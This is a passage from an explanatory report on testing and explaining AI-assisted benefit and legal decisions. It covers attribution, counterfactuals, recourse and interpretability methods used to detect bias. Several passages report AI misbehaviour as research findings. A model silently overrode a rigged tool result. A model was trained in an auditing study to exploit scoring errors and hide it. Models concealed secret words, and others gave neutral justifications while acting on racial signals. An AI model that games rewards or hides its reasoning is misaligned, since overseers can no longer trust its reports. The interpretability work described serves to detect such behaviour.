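That figure depends on a strict rule. A combination of phrases that must all be present counts as unreliable if even one of them is about Bob. This holds even if the combination lowers the score against Andy, which might mean that the model is telling the two men apart. The researchers also stress that their interactions reproduce the model's score for every masked version of the case. But a formula with a separate term for every combination can reproduce any set of scores, so the match alone does not show that the model works this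 way. Their better argument is that a small number of interactions accounts for nearly all of the score. Attribution is still useful in this case because the model's answer, "Assault", was correct, so reading the verdict alone could not reveal that the model may have relied on facts about Bob to judge Andy.

### Passages that convinced the metrics and not the lawyers

Attribution can also produce a readable explanation by extracting the highest-scoring passages. In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) tested whether lawyers would accept such passages as reasons. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small model for legal text, to predict from a case's facts whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The data included 3,146 cases, half with violations. The model's F1 score was 0.77, where 1 would mean no missed violations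 and no false alarms.

Two techniques, MaRC and ISR, extracted passages. MaRC learns a mask that hides as much of the text as possible while preserving the prediction. ISR applies several scoring methods to each case, including LIME, gradients and random scores, and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

Two automatic measures then tested how much the model's confidence depended on the passages. Both start from the confidence that the full text adds over a blank document. Sufficiency is the share of that gain that remains when the model is given only the passages, and comprehensiveness is the share that is lost when the passages are removed. If the model is 90% confident with the full text and 50% confident with a blank one, a sufficiency of 0.61 means that the passages alone give about 74% confidence, and a comprehensiveness of 0.78 means that removing them lowers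 confidence to about 59%.

| Technique | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases in which the passages neither supported nor sufficed for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not judged |

For the last column, one legal expert picked out passages from ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second expert, who did not see the rest of each case, then judged 30 sets of passages, ten from the first expert and ten from each technique. The second expert judged whether each set supported finding a violation and whether it was enough to conclude that one had occurred. Namazov and colleagues report that the first expert's passages did far better than those from either technique.

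The lawyers objected mainly that they could not understand the extracts. Some were nouns without a verb, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)", and others were fragments such as "stated that, based". The extracts often cut off important legal facts halfway. The human expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them and kept the chronology, which matters in fair trial cases. Those passages totalled 3,959 tokens, compared with 5,183 for MaRC's.

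MaRC's good automatic scores are compatible with the expert's verdict, because the measures track which text affects the model's output, and a broken phrase can affect it without being a reason anyone could give. MaRC also has an advantage on these measures, since its mask is trained for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. ISR's selection method favours only comprehensiveness, and its sufficiency was barely better than chance, so the conflict between the metrics and the lawyers mainly concerns MaRC.

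The study was small, with one expert judging ten cases, and its model predicts a label instead of writing text. It also does not settle whether the model relied on poor grounds or on sensible facts that the extraction broke into fragments. Testers could avoid some of this fragmentation by scoring whole sentences or documents. Highlighted words also puzzled the lawyers in the studies that Górski describes. Telling a tribunal that removing the note cut refusals from 90% to 60% would be more useful than showing it a letter with "missed" highlighted in red.

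### Why the EU Court mentioned counterfactuals

An applicant can learn from an attribution score how much a fact mattered, but she needs a counterfactual explanation to learn what would have produced a grant. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

The Court had required a concise and easily understood explanation, and a counterfactual is short and concerns the person's own data. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) connects the suggestion to an influential 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, which proposed using counterfactuals to explain decisions "without opening the black box". Keeping the box closed makes counterfactuals attractive to companies with trade secrets. A counterfactual also helps people contest a decision. If the applicant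 learns that a rest within 50 metres would have led to a grant, she knows which evidence to send.

To find the counterfactual for a language model, someone has to edit the file and rerun the model. The edit should change one fact and nothing else, which is hard in ordinary prose. In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues described earlier, rephrasing a question without changing its meaning altered roughly one verdict in six. A careful tester would therefore also run versions that reword the physiotherapist's report but keep its content, and would count only the effect of changing the fact beyond the effect of rewording.

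A true counterfactual can still mislead people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank's system refuses her a loan and recommends raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, which assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also work and that being 34 instead of 32 makes no difference. She may also assume that people in similar circumstances would get the same advice. With a complicated model, all of these assumptions can be false even though the statement about $14,000 was correct.

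Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides the explanation should check these assumptions and print the results on an "explanation card". Their example uses a simple decision tree trained on old German credit data. According to the card, the applicant should build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks. This advice is listed as valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and housing makes no difference. The card also includes a warning that a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision. Günther and colleagues prove that readers can learn nothing reliable about how the model behaves from a counterfactual with no surrounding region in which it holds.

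The cards move the burden of interpretation from the applicant to the provider, the only one who can carry out the checks. But nobody has yet tested them on users, and they exist only for data in columns, where a card can include a condition such as "savings above 100 Deutschmarks". A case file has no such columns, so the nearest equivalent for the benefit letter would be a list of the changes an agency had tested, such as different resting distances and wordings of the report, with the refusal rate for each.

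### A family with two grounds against it

In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) examines explanations that are entirely correct but don't help. Conventional rule programs make the decisions in this study and language models only explain them, so the actual grounds are known.

In one example, a family applies for public housing in the United States. Its net assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and it owns a home that it could live in. Either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small model, received the rules and the application. It explained that the family's assets were over the limit and cited the right regulation. If the family brought its assets below $100,000 and reapplied, the agency would still refuse because of the home.

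The general rule concerns independent grounds, each of which is a smallest set of facts that is enough for a refusal by itself. An explanation offers recourse only if it cites at least one changeable fact from every independent ground. If *C* is the set of changeable facts cited and *R*₁ to *R*ₖ are the grounds, then:

recourse is possible if and only if *C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The proof assumes that the request stays the same, because a student refused one kind of grant does not obtain recourse by applying for another. If the explanation cites no fact from one of the grounds for refusal, changing the cited facts leaves that ground intact, so the refusal stands. If it cites at least one fact from every ground, the remaining facts are not enough to force a refusal, so some change to the cited facts must lead to approval.

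The family's case has two grounds, its net assets and its home. Gemma's explanation cited only the assets. Even with an explanation that cited both, the family might face a practical problem that the rule doesn't account for, because selling the home could push its assets back over the limit.

Arunkumar converted seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover food assistance, public housing and student aid in the United States, and four control access to computer systems. Under six of the seven, when a refusal had several independent grounds, acting on any single correct reason would not have reversed it in 95% to 100% of cases. The exception was a set of GitHub permissions in which every ground involved the user's role, so changing the role addressed them all. These percentages weight every possible combination of facts equally, so they are not rates among real applicants.

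### How often the models' explanations could help

Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 refusals, and Arunkumar compared each explanation with the program's full list of grounds. Half of the refusals had more than one ground. On those, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases. The rate ranged from 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion weights, and from 23% to 70% for those with 8 to 21 billion.

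Performance fell as grounds multiplied. The table shows the average share of explanations that gave recourse.

| Independent grounds | Small open models | Small open models told to name every rule | Four open models with reasoning switched on | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

More reasoning effort helped some frontier models with the hardest cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gained only two points.

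The usual check on an explanation, whether its reasons are correct, did not detect the failures. When a refusal had one ground, this check scored a helpful explanation from a small model above an unhelpful one about 93% of the time. When a refusal had several grounds, it scored the helpful explanation higher 49% of the time across all 20 models, where guessing would give 50%. Models acting as judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were true, rating 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. The results improved when Arunkumar asked the judges whether the person would succeed after changing exactly the facts named. GPT-6 Luna then ranked a helpful explanation above an unhelpful one 97% of the time, but a weaker judge did so only 67% of the time.

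An agency that reviews letters for accuracy could therefore approve thousands that lead people to fix the wrong thing. Telling the model to name every rule behind the refusal is a simple change that raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models with the most room to improve. Asking the model to tell the person what to change made almost no difference for the three models tested. Giving the model the complete list of grounds from the decision program worked best, with an average success rate of 95% for the same three models. Withholding the policy lowered the success rate. Gemma-4-31B, the best open model, fell from 100% to 15% on public housing when given only the application and the refusal.

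These figures are upper limits, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would work, even if it doesn't specify that change. Arunkumar also tested the changes that the explanations proposed. When 13 models wrote directly to the applicant, between 8% and 56% of their explanations contained advice that worked as written, compared with 37% to 95% on the more generous measure.

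In 45% to 86% of the refusals with more than one ground under the three benefit programs, facts that the applicant can't change, such as age or citizenship, were enough for a refusal. No advice would have helped in those cases. A correct explanation would include this, but the study did not test whether models' explanations do.

American credit law already comes close to requiring lenders to give every reason for a refusal. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains, a lender that refuses credit must give reasons that "relate only to those factors actually scored" and may not leave out a principal reason. The consumer regulator said in 2022 that this applied equally to complex algorithms. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the statutory duty remains.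 The rules also advise lenders that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Arunkumar observes that if a refusal had more reasons than the notice listed, a lender could follow this advice and still leave the applicant without recourse.

When a language model makes the decision itself, there is no program to list the grounds, so a tester has to find them by editing the file. This is harder when several grounds would each have been enough for the refusal, because changing only one doesn't change the outcome, and that ground could appear irrelevant. The two mentions of the 200-metre walk posed the same difficulty, so the tester has to change facts in combination.

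### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

The EU AI Act may give an agency reason to prefer some of these methods over others. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten of them from 1 to 5 on properties such as accuracy, stability and brevity, and weighted the ratings by what they think each article of the Act requires. On their reading of Article 86, an explanation should be short, include every factor that influenced the output and no others, and change little when the input changes slightly. Gemma's letter to the family would fail this standard because it left out a ground that was enough for the refusal.

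SHAP scored highest for Article 86, with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for short if-then rules, scored 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to choose rules, scored 0.67. LIME received the lowest possible mark for stability, and the same formula gives it 0.40 overall. The formula also gives 0.67 for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals.

The ranking summarizes expert opinion, not experimental results. ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores do not prove compliance. Averaging the scores lets one strength offset a serious weakness. For example, Anchors came second despite the lowest mark for stability, so an applicant who asked twice for an explanation might receive two different rules.

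SHAP's full marks for accuracy are also open to question. Sovrano and colleagues credit it with identifying all the contributing factors and only those. Günther and colleagues show that someone reading the scores often could not tell what would happen if a fact changed. In one of their medical examples, the scores for age rise from younger to older patients, so a doctor would expect a particular patient's predicted risk to grow with age. When the researchers raised only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell because the scores for other facts also changed. Someone contesting a decision needs to know what a change would do, so a high mark for SHAP is weak evidence that its output would help them.

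### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations also affect whether people contest a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some participants read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and some read no explanation.

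On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

The release describes no group that received a false explanation, so the study did not test whether truth makes a difference. It probably would not in a design like this, because the participants had only the text and no file to compare it with. People who read the same words would react the same way on average, whether the words were true or invented. Truth could affect the intention to appeal only if false explanations read differently or conflicted with something the person already knew. The second happened in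 *Dun & Bradstreet*, where the customer noticed that the refusal did not fit the good credit standing the company had reported to her.

Appeals may fall because people with no case give up, which is welcome, or because fluent but false explanations persuade people to accept wrong decisions, which is harmful. Courts and agencies would see the same fall either way, so they should not treat it as a sign that their explanations are good. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes correcting errors from respecting the litigant's dignity as reasons for letting people contest a ruling. A false explanation could make people feel respected while making errors harder to correct.

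Research on real cases could separate these effects, but there is little of it. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI used in the UK justice system had affected the people whose legal matters it helped to handle. In a useful experiment, researchers would give people a case file with a true or a false explanation of the decision, make some of the decisions wrong, and measure whether the people with wrong decisions were the ones who appealed.

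## What can be read from a model's internal computation

Editing an applicant's file and rerunning the model can show that a fact mattered, but not how the model got from that fact to a refusal. Anyone with the model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, or change them while it runs. The activations might show that the model had inferred something about the applicant that its chain of thought never mentions, such as that she is a foreign national. However, it is difficult to find out what the activations represent.

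### From neurons to features

A neuron is a unit inside a layer that combines many inputs into one number. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read a model one neuron at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, attributes this partly to superposition. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept across many of them.

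Suppose a network had only two neurons to represent three concepts. It could represent disability as (1, 0), rent as (−0.5, 0.87) and nationality as (−0.5, −0.87). A value of −0.5 on the first neuron would fit both rent and nationality, so nobody could interpret that neuron by itself. The two values together identify the concept if only one is present. If all three are present, the pairs add up to (0, 0).

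A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such patterns. It rewrites an activation as a sum:

activation ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of values, called a direction, and each *a* is the strength of that pattern on the current token. A direction together with its strength is called a feature. The network is trained to rebuild the activation accurately while using few features at once. It can have millions of features, but perhaps one or two hundred are active on any one token.

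This training doesn't label features, so researchers usually label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active, and they can get this wrong even in simple cases. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that sets out Anthropic's method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took one feature to represent sums that end in 5, but it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Likewise, a feature labeled "foreign applicant" might actually respond to translated documents. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write the label from the feature's direction alone, so people don't have to read the example texts, but someone still has to test whether the label is right.

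### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which features led to one output token and how those features affected one another. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons, which processes the information at each token. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces the neuron blocks with features that imitate their outputs. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to all the later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

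The substitute imitates the original model imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers calculate what its features missed and add it back as "error nodes". The substitute's numbers then match the original model's exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes. They also copy the original model's attention pattern, which records how much each token drew on each earlier one, and hold it fixed.

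The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. The line from a source *s* to a target *t* has a weight:

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*ₛ is how active the source is and *w* is the strength of its connection to the target. In an example with invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 6 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 3 to a "Texas" feature. If a "state" feature adds 1 and another feature subtracts 0.5, the "Texas" feature receives 3.5 and becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. Because the attention pattern stays fixed, the incoming contributions add up to the target's whole input.

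Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of lines, so the researchers remove the nodes and lines that have the least effect on the output. Their default settings cut the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and reduce the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. They then manually group features with related meanings.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". They examined whether the model worked out the state first or had learned to link Dallas directly with Austin. The attribution graph showed that it did both. Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", and a separate path led directly from Dallas to Austin.

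The graph describes the substitute model, so the finding was still only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with words that were not capitals.

The researchers then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is better evidence than suppression alone. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from writing "Austin", but it is hard to see why it would name California's capital unless the researchers had changed the step that represents the state.

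In a similar test on the benefit file, a researcher would look for features that represent how soon the applicant has to rest, replace them with features from a file in which she rests after 30 metres, and check whether the model drafts a grant. If it did, that would be some evidence that the 50-metre rule was part of the cause of the refusal and not just its justification.

### How much the graphs leave out

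The Dallas prompt is nine words long and is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was a small production model from October 2024.

Part of the remainder is in the error nodes. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reproduce about 22% of the original's neuron outputs, by a standardised measure of error. Ameisen and colleagues ran a substitute without any correction in a small 18-layer model, and it chose the same next token as the original half the time on prompts that left out the easiest tokens. On one prompt, a request for malicious code in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show why the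 model had refused.

The fixed attention pattern is a more serious problem for legal files. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model did this by selecting which option to attend to, and the method doesn't explain that selection. The researchers found many cases where this made their graphs "essentially useless". A model that reads a case file also has to select a few relevant sentences from thousands of tokens. A graph might show that the sentence about the shop led to "refuse" without showing why the model attended to it more than to the physiotherapist's report.

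Graphs normally include only active features, so they also miss features that the model suppressed. If the note about the missed appointment stopped the model from treating the physiotherapist's report as favourable, the important feature would be inactive and the graph would normally omit it.

Reading a graph takes skill. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of lines, and Ameisen and colleagues say it takes "considerable time and effort" to understand. Each graph explains only one token, while a benefit letter has several hundred. If the model reasons before it answers, refusal may gradually become more likely over many sentences.

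Interventions partly confirm the graphs. The influence that a graph assigned to one feature over another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the same change had similar effects in the substitute and the original one layer later, and increasingly different effects over the following layers. Long chains of reasoning are therefore the least reliable part of a graph.

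Later work has made the method easier to use. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt it, and free software now produces graphs for small open-weight models such as Qwen3-4B. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, found another fault in the method. In a toy model whose workings were known, the substitute could turn a process of several steps into a sum of single steps and still give the right outputs. The penalty for using many features encouraged this. The paper also found preliminary evidence of the same fault in real language models. In a benefit case, a graph with this fault might show nationality leading straight to "refuse" when the model had first inferred that the applicant was likely to exaggerate.

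### Turning an activation into words

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one trained to turn an activation into text and the other to rebuild the activation from that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers. The score depends on how close this list is to the original activation:

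score = 1 − (average squared distance from original to rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance from original to mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and a score of 1 means it is a perfect copy. Training requires no human labelling. It adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original activation, and rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate.

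The score would be just as high if the two models developed a code that people couldn't read. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the initial training, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

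In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 used a software tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this account. It also covered part of what the 2025 graphs had left out, by showing that the model attended more strongly to its own earlier answer than to the tool's result. A court would want to detect the same behaviour in a model that settles on a refusal before it reaches the medical evidence.

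Anthropic tested the method in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. This training produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent had to find the reason for these habits without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of the research, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the method. Without it, the agent succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even when it had other interpretability tools.

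This is a real improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. It also benefited from earlier research that had located the relevant information near the middle of the network. The output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned the individual habits but not the motive. When the agent could search the pretraining data, which contained documents about the scoring errors, ordinary text search worked well and the autoencoder did not improve the results.

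### When the words are false

Anthropic warns that the text can be wrong. For one short poem about a rabbit, the verbaliser's output included "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such inventions did not become rarer as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred across several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for statements about the prompt. A court would be interested in statements about the model's reasoning, but nobody can look up whether those are true.

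Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the score itself. In their example, a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second could be false or missing without lowering the score. In their terms, the score tests whether a text identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. They worry that a regulator who has heard that the method reveals a model's thoughts will treat its output as testimony, or treat an omission from that output as proof of innocence.

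Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a partial answer by editing the text and observing how the model's output changes. In one test, the model was going to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the verbaliser's text mentioned rabbits before the line began. They replaced the rabbit words with mouse words, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed a statement that even numbers earn a reward into one that even numbers earn a penalty, and the model gave more odd numbers.

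Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal connection, but argue that the tests leave open whether the activation was a belief, an instruction or just a tendency towards a certain output. This distinction matters for research on what models believe, but it matters less in the benefit case, where the applicant needs to know whether information about her changed the result. Šekrst and Geld also object that the method lacks an independent check in the cases it was built for, such as hidden motives. This objection applies less to legal decisions, because anyone can see whether the letter is a refusal or a grant.

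The verbaliser also requires a lot of computation. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For a case file longer than that, someone would have to choose which tokens to examine.

Researchers are already working on the errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a system that first reconstructs the source text from the activation, without access to the question. A separate model then answers the question from that reconstruction alone, so the question cannot prompt an invented reading of the activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing the difference between two activations in words. When the method was used to compare models trained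 to conceal a secret word with the original models, it recovered the word in most cases. It could also compare activations from two copies of a file that differ only in the applicant's nationality, although a secret word is much easier to identify than a change in how evidence affects a model's output.

### A concept can be present without affecting the result

If a file includes the word "Brazilian", some of the model's activations will reflect it. Finding nationality in the activations therefore proves only that the model processed the file. A study of mortgage decisions shows how much the information present in a model's activations can differ from the information that affects its output.

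In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested the model Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of White Americans in the other. The model approved 27.13% of the first group and 27.27% of the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. But inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared at the last one.

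The researchers then steered the model by adding multiples of this average difference to its activations. For 32 approved applications with White-associated names, they shifted the activations in the other group's direction. Nearly all the approvals became refusals when they did this in the middle layers at the greatest strength. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction changed few decisions. The pattern was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5-14B, and steering did not reliably change decisions in Llama-3.1-8B.

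Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that checking a model's decisions is not enough, because a hidden signal could start to matter under different conditions. That is a good reason to look inside a model before buying it, but their results do not show that race affected any of the approvals or refusals the model had already produced. The pushes were 5 to 40 times as large as the average difference that the names themselves made, so they show what the model would do with a much stronger signal than the names gave it.

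As a control, the researchers also added differences between names of the same racial group. These had much less effect, which suggests that the signal concerns race and not just any change of name. But these differences were also smaller, which may explain part of the weaker effect.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) examines whether a person's background could affect a model's hiring decision through how competent the model takes them to be. The researchers measured this perceived competence using the difference between the model's activations on statements by experts and by beginners. Shifting Gemma-2-2B's activations towards "expert" raised the share of 111 job applicants it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and shifting them the other way lowered the share to 24.8%. In a separate task where users asked work-related questions, mentioning only a demographic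 trait could shift the same measure, even when the difficulty of the language in the answers barely changed. These results make it plausible that background affects hiring through perceived competence, but they do not establish that any candidate lost a job that way, because the change to the activations was again artificial.

A researcher can show that a concept caused an output only by removing the concept, or replacing it at its natural strength, on the same file and counting the results. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) came close to this. In the study, models screened real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. The models showed little bias with simple instructions, but after the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage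 points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

For the open-weight models, the researchers then found the directions that separated the groups and moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint along those directions. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1 point, while average acceptance rates in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Because the intervention shrank the gap and changed little else, most of the gap must have depended on information along those directions.

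A researcher can also replace an activation with one copied from another run, which is called activation patching. Suppose a model refuses a claim in 80% of runs when the applicant is Brazilian and in 70% when she is a citizen. If the researcher copies the activations that represent nationality from the citizen's run into the Brazilian applicant's run and refusals fall to 72%, those activations account for eight of the ten percentage points between the two rates. A careful test would also patch in something irrelevant, such as the activations for a different case number, to check that copying alone does not lower the rate.

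A negative result is harder to interpret. A model may have several routes to the same output, so blocking one may change nothing. The model may also produce an effect without using a recognisable concept. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) used patching to test whether Llama 3 8B processed the words "black" and "white" as races or as colours. Training meant to make the model safer had increased its implicit bias by making it less aware of race. The absence of any sign of a protected trait in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model is unbiased.

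### Did the applicant's nationality affect the refusal?

Suppose nationality has no bearing on this benefit, but the applicant's form records that she is Brazilian. She tells a tribunal that the model refused her because she is foreign. The table compares what each method could contribute to testing her claim.

| Method | What a positive result would show | What a negative result could not exclude |
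|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The model represented her nationality, or inferred it from other facts | A signal spread over many features |
| Attribution graph | A possible route from her nationality to "refuse", which still needs testing | Effects through attention, error nodes or earlier tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | The model probably registered her as foreign at that point in the text | An influence at another layer or token, or one that the text omits |
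| Strengthening the nationality signal | The model could react to nationality under some conditions | An effect at a layer the researcher did not test |
| Removing or replacing the signal | Information about nationality contributed to refusals on this file | Other routes through the model |
| Varying the nationality in the file | The stated nationality changed how often the model refuses | The influence of other clues to nationality, and effects too small to detect |

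The last method is the best for most purposes. It tests the real model on the real file with the signal at its natural strength, it works on closed models, and a tribunal can understand the result. It also doesn't require a theory of where a model stores information. Tripathy and Buckmann's sparse autoencoders found no feature for race, although steering had shown that a signal was there.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) applied the method at scale, varying the stated traits of job candidates across 29 models and 177 occupations. After post-training, the models chose disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical ones, but chose women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. Human employers in earlier experiments had favoured White candidates, so a tribunal cannot infer the direction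 of a model's bias from human prejudice. The researchers also measured how traits affected the decision at each layer of several models, which helped to locate the disadvantage for disabled candidates, but the evidence that it existed came from changing the profiles.

A small effect takes many runs to detect. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 80% of 1,000 runs that describe the applicant as Brazilian, and in 75% of 1,000 runs that describe the same applicant as a citizen. The margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points, so the 5-point gap is probably real.

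A difference in rates also does not prove that nationality decided this particular letter. If being Brazilian never prevents a refusal, then 5 of every 80 refusals, or about 6%, would not have happened without it, but the rates don't show whether the applicant's letter was one of them. If the agency had kept the random numbers used for her letter, it could try rerunning the model with the same numbers and only the nationality changed, but models do not always reproduce an output even under fixed settings.

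A name can also affect individual decisions without causing a difference in overall rates. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, the software always chose the higher-scoring answer, so there was no random draw. Changing the name changed the decision in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, 12 times in favour of the White-associated name and 10 times in favour of the other. A person in one of those pairs could truthfully say that a different name would have changed the answer, although the overall figures show no discrimination. Race would not necessarily be the reason, because another name from the same group might also have changed the answer. The applicant's tester should therefore try several nationalities and some harmless edits of the same length.

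Varying the stated nationality is least informative when the rest of the file also reveals it. If a tester changed "Brazilian" on the form, the applicant's name, her place of birth and a medical report translated from Portuguese would remain. If refusals stayed the same, the model might still have been reacting to those clues. Changing all of them would produce a different file, perhaps with different medical evidence.

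An internal test can provide further evidence here. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. Models still treated the candidates differently, and gave neutral justifications in their written reasoning. Neutralising the race directions, which the researchers had found using unrelated examples, greatly reduced the gap. A researcher could do the same with nationality without changing the benefit file. If refusals then fell, the tribunal would have evidence that nationality mattered, whichever part of the file the model had inferred it from. The direction might also carry related information, such as the language of a document or how long someone has lived in the country, so the researcher would need to test those separately.

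The other advantage of internal methods is that nobody has to suspect nationality in advance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" in the message to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. The verbaliser's text led them to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. An agency that saw similar text about an applicant would have a reason to rerun her file with a different nationality, even if she had never complained about discrimination.

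## Finding training text that matches an output

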